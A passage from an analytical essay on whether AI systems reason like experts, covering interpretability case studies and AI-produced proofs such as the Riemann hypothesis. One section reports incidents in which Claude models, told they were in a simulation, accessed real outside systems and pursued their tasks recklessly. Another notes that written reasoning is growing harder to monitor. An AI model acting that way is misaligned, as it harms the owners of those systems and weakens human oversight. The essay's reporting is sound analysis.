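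This result nearly meets the mechanism criterion, which requires that changing an internal state for a relevant feature changes the answer accordingly. It is weaker evidence of expert reasoning, because high blood pressure late in pregnancy is the textbook sign of preeclampsia, and a shallow matcher could also have learned that link. A case with conflicting evidence would be more informative. For example, if a repeat measurement showed normal blood pressure, the preeclampsia features should become less active and the features for the alternative diagnosis more active.

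Another of their cases is less clear. A 45-year-old man has had a month of worsening tiredness and breathlessness, with swollen ankles in the evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain and wrote an orderly rationale that mentioned both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. On the map, the symptoms fed into features for heart failure. The features for acute coronary syndrome, which promoted the question about chest pain, received only weak input from the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had weighed the two diagnoses against each other, though a reader of the rationale would probably have assumed it had.

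*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are successes. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that a model can form and use a diagnostic hypothesis internally, but not how often models do so, especially with patients whose symptoms don't point to one disease.

### From one answer to an agent's run

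All these circuits come from networks that produced a single move, word or number. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and some of the information it uses is in the written history that the scaffold returns to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability for agents, but the methods it covers, such as circuit analysis and swapping activity between runs, come from research on models that were not running as agents. To explain why an agent dropped a hypothesis at step 40, researchers would have to trace that hypothesis through both the network and the text.

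Findings from small networks may not apply to large ones either. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model on multiplication and gave it a blank position before each digit of the answer. The model learned to represent the carry explicitly in that position. This is consistent with the research on heuristics, because the large models' training data never forced them to carry systematically. Two models can therefore learn the same skill through different mechanisms, and so may two generations of Claude. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly in a laboratory. Othello players can see all 64 squares of the board, while a physician works with missing and unreliable information.

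Some leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

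One of Lindsey's reasons is directly relevant to the study of reasoning traces. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models reason more without writing it down, a trace gives less evidence about how they reason, and internal evidence matters more.

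The larger aim may still be achievable despite the change of priorities. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to work out how those neurons combine over a long agent run.

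Partial tools may be enough for some questions about expertise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Applied to a diagnostic agent, the lens might show whether the model's representation of an infection weakens after a scan finds no source for it. If it doesn't weaken, but the agent writes in its trace that the infection now looks unlikely, researchers could suppress the representation and see whether the agent orders different tests. Outsiders could try this on open models, but only the developers could try it on the strongest closed ones.

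## Cases from research and real-world use

Reports of what AI systems have achieved in research are like medical case reports, which can establish that a drug sometimes causes a rash but not how often. A system that solves a famous open problem cannot have recalled a stored answer. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, and a correct proof does not show how the system found it.

A success also practically rules out a system that only reuses answers from similar-looking problems. But a system that tried known techniques more or less blindly, and used a computer to reject the failures, might still have a fair chance of succeeding. Telling that system apart from an expert requires knowing the steps it took.

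### From a side result to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is at most roughly √x. For x = 10^16, that means an error of around a hundred million in a count of about 280 trillion. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros control these errors. He thought that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line.

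In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis and failed to prove it, but found a new result about the distribution of primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance in the subject, but stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

Claude did most of the work on this project. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result, worked out how it related to earlier research and took responsibility for communicating it. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of its finding at first, then offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate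 it. It also worked with another member of staff to produce a version for Lean, a proof checker that verifies every inference by computer.

Claude's doubt about its correct result could reflect calibrated confidence, or it could reflect a learned suspicion of any claim related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis has attracted false proofs for generations, and a model could have picked up that suspicion from what people write about it. One correct result is not enough to distinguish these explanations. There would be stronger evidence of calibration if Claude doubted its wrong results more than its right ones.

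On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, reports that volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the usual hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. These checks make the result very secure, and they don't depend on trusting the system that found it.

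### Who had which idea

The proof adapts a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there are few points of some kind, he built a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so the number of points N is at most D. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity m at every point, meaning that the zero counts m times, then

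N ≤ D / m

and the limit gets tighter as m grows, provided that D grows more slowly. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, though, and whole numbers don't have derivatives. The method therefore had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them new, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. He and Claude began looking at theta lifts, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could stand in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested chaining √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He also says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the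 final argument needed.

So a person chose the goal and the analogy, and the model worked out how far to push the analogy and had the technical skill to carry it through. The main source for this division of work is Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and described weeks of confusing work within days of finishing it. Still, he admits that he does not fully understand his own most famous result, and people do not usually invent that kind of admission.

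The proof also shows that Claude was bad at judging what to leave out. Written out in words, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. The surgeons who taught the airway operation made the opposite mistake and left out steps that a beginner needed. Knowing what a reader can do without is part of expertise. At that stage, neither Claude nor Alpöge had found a short way to make the argument.

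Mathematicians could certify the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis well before they could explain it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it. He has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft had 265 pages and derived the hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality still depended on thirteen statements the draft did not prove.

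### Known techniques in a new arrangement

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis used many old ingredients. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. An earlier result on the same problem could be described the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics by an unreleased model, including a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, whereas the hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros at ½. The result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8), or about 10^14 for x = 10^16. That is a million times larger than the error under the full hypothesis, but nobody had ruled out zeros in any such strip before.

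*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes one verdict that there was "nothing much" original in this proof. The model's paper includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari was more impressed by the result, writing that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

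Experts often recombine known techniques, so it would be odd to count recombination against a system. The physicists who sorted problems by conservation of energy had not discovered that law, and Hatano and Inagaki's adaptive expert can modify a known procedure as well as invent a new one. Whether the system has some grasp of what each technique is for matters more. The chain of theta lifts looks like a good example of such a grasp. Someone had to see what multiplicity contributes to Stepanov's argument and find something else that could contribute it. Matching on the surface features of the problem would not suggest the substitute, because it looks nothing like multiplicity.

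A second proof in OpenAI's October collection does not use the usual technique. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted the same result for fractions. The obvious plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using only polynomial equations. An algorithm for fractions would then also solve the problem for whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody could find such a definition. As Leech and colleagues explain, the model's 62-page proof does without one. It relies instead on two other new results from the same collection.

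A routine expert would have kept looking for the missing description. The model changed its approach, as an adaptive expert ideally would, but the finished proof doesn't show how it came to do so. It may have understood why the usual plan was stuck, or it may have tried several plans and written up the one that worked.

A rough calculation suggests that blind recombination is a less plausible explanation than it sounds. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result in the collection took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Suppose that a proof involves five choices, each between ten plausible techniques, and that trying one combination takes 20,000 tokens. There are 100,000 combinations, and 20 million tokens are enough to try 1,000 of them, so a blind search would succeed about one time in a hundred. A model that does much better must either be choosing promising techniques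 to begin with, as chess masters do with moves, or be testing each choice separately, which would take only 50 attempts. Experts do both. The figures for the proof are invented, however, and real proofs don't divide up so neatly.

Other results needed less of a conceptual leap. Verdugo (2026) got the proof in *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* from a conversation with GPT-6 Astra in September. The problem extends a puzzle about hiring, in which an employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. A good strategy picks the best applicant with probability at least 1/e (about 37 per cent). In Verdugo's version, the employer selects a group, subject to a rule about which applicants can be chosen together, and a good strategy picks each member of the best group with at least the same probability.

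Two days later, while finishing the manuscript, Verdugo discovered that four other researchers had just posted the same result with an essentially identical approach. Perhaps any capable reader of the literature would soon have found this proof. Or, if the other group had also asked a language model, the model may give everyone the same approach. In either case, the coincidence suggests that the proof was close to existing work.

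### A counterexample too large to draw

In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Much less is known about this disproof beyond the proof itself. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and how many edges you have to walk along to get from one corner to the farthest one. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that n − d edges are always enough for a shape with n sides in d dimensions. For a cube, which has six sides in three dimensions, that gives three edges, which is the distance between its opposite corners.

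Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 that needed 5 per cent more edges than Hirsch allowed. That left open a weaker claim, that some polynomial in n and d always limits the number of edges. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains why this mattered. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, is usually described as a walk from corner to corner. If the corners can be too far apart, no version of the method that sticks to such walks can always be fast.

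OpenAI's model proved that they can be. Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, had not read the proof when she wrote about it but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She considers the result remarkably strong because it still holds when each step may cross a face of somewhat higher dimension instead of a single edge. Her figure for the smallest shape in the construction, 10^(10^19) dimensions, came from an AI system. If that figure is right, the model needed a general argument about shapes that nobody could list, because it could not have found the construction by generating shapes and measuring them, as a program might find a small counterexample.

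OpenAI also released an algorithm for linear programming, the problem that the simplex method solves. Older algorithms with guaranteed speed could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the data had more digits. The new algorithm doesn't, which settles what Huiberts regards as the other big open problem in optimisation.

These cases provide almost no information about the workflow behind the results. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing the work took or how much people guided it. The preprint could have come from one prompt or from months of guidance like Alpöge's.

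Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were more open about their November paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. Their algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness, a combination researchers had sought for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, highlighted the statement on his blog. The three have no obvious reason to give away credit for a major result, so their statement is good evidence of where the ideas came from. They did not say in it how many bad ideas the model also produced.

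### Told it was a simulation

Mathematics suits language-model agents unusually well because mistakes can be caught at once. In security tests that went wrong in 2026, nothing stopped the models when they misread their situation. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

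The models reasonably started from what the testers had told them. Suppose that statements that a system is simulated are true 99 times out of 100, and that a model then sees something 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about one in six, so it would still be correct to conclude that the system is probably simulated.

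An agent should still stop and ask when there is a one-in-six chance of damaging a stranger's system, because asking takes little effort. The officer in the burning house ordered his crew out because of a mismatch, but the models explained theirs away, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it blamed the simulated spectrum and submitted the molecule it had just ruled out. The incidents show that newer models can still fail in this way when much more is at stake.

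Four incidents are too few to establish a rate, and it is also unknown how people would behave. A human tester whose employer had promised a sealed test network might also dismiss the first odd sign, though a professional should ideally check with the employer by the second or third. Researchers could measure this by hiding signs of a real system in a sealed test and counting how many models and human testers stop to ask.

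### The attempts that nobody reports

The October collection is a rare case in which a company published the number of attempts. Its model tried about 4,000 problems, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that it produced 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. The table combines these numbers with the percentages that Leech and colleagues gave on 10 October.

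| | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI listed as fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 4% |

Someone who read only the manuscripts could not tell whether the success rate was 6 per cent or 60. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent, so the choice of problems may matter a great deal. Even so, 6 per cent is not a poor result. Specialists had failed to solve these problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking time on average. Few mathematicians would expect to settle one open problem in 17 with so little thinking time.

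The low success rate affects what the successes imply about other work. A proof checker such as Lean rejects bad proofs before anyone relies on them, so a model that fails 94 times in 100 can still publish almost no errors. In this collection, many proofs had no certificate yet, and the list of changes already included three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Physicians have no equivalent of Lean, so they would have to sort the same mixture of brilliant and useless ideas by hand.

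Selection can also make a system look broader than it is. A company might try its model on every famous problem and announce only the ones that suit it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that this worry no longer applies after November. For three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for, so nobody can have picked it afterwards for being easy for AI.

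He is right about the choice of problem, but the number of attempts is a separate issue. Claude had already failed at the same hypothesis in August, and other failures at Anthropic or elsewhere may have gone unreported. A system with a 5 per cent chance per independent attempt has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 (1 − 0.95^20). The number of attempts doesn't diminish the proof, but it matters a lot for predicting whether the system would solve the next problem of that kind. The help Claude had matters too. The science journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

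People's failures go uncounted too, because most drafts of attempted proofs are never made public, and this makes a fair comparison hard. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician did release a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

One exception is the series of Polymath projects, in which mathematicians worked on open problems together in public. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running two of them, one in 2010 on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and one in 2015–16 on the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns of overlap that must appear in any large enough collection of sets. Neither group settled its conjecture. OpenAI's model later settled both, in papers released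 on the same day in November 2026. The public discussions still show which approaches the groups tried and why they gave them up.

A record of human work on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has been online since 2010, but no comparable record exists for the model. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results. It called them reasoning traces, a name that Leech and colleagues reject because the summaries are compressed. A summary written after a success is likely to leave out the dead ends, which could show whether the model dropped an approach because it understood the obstacle or only because the attempt had failed.
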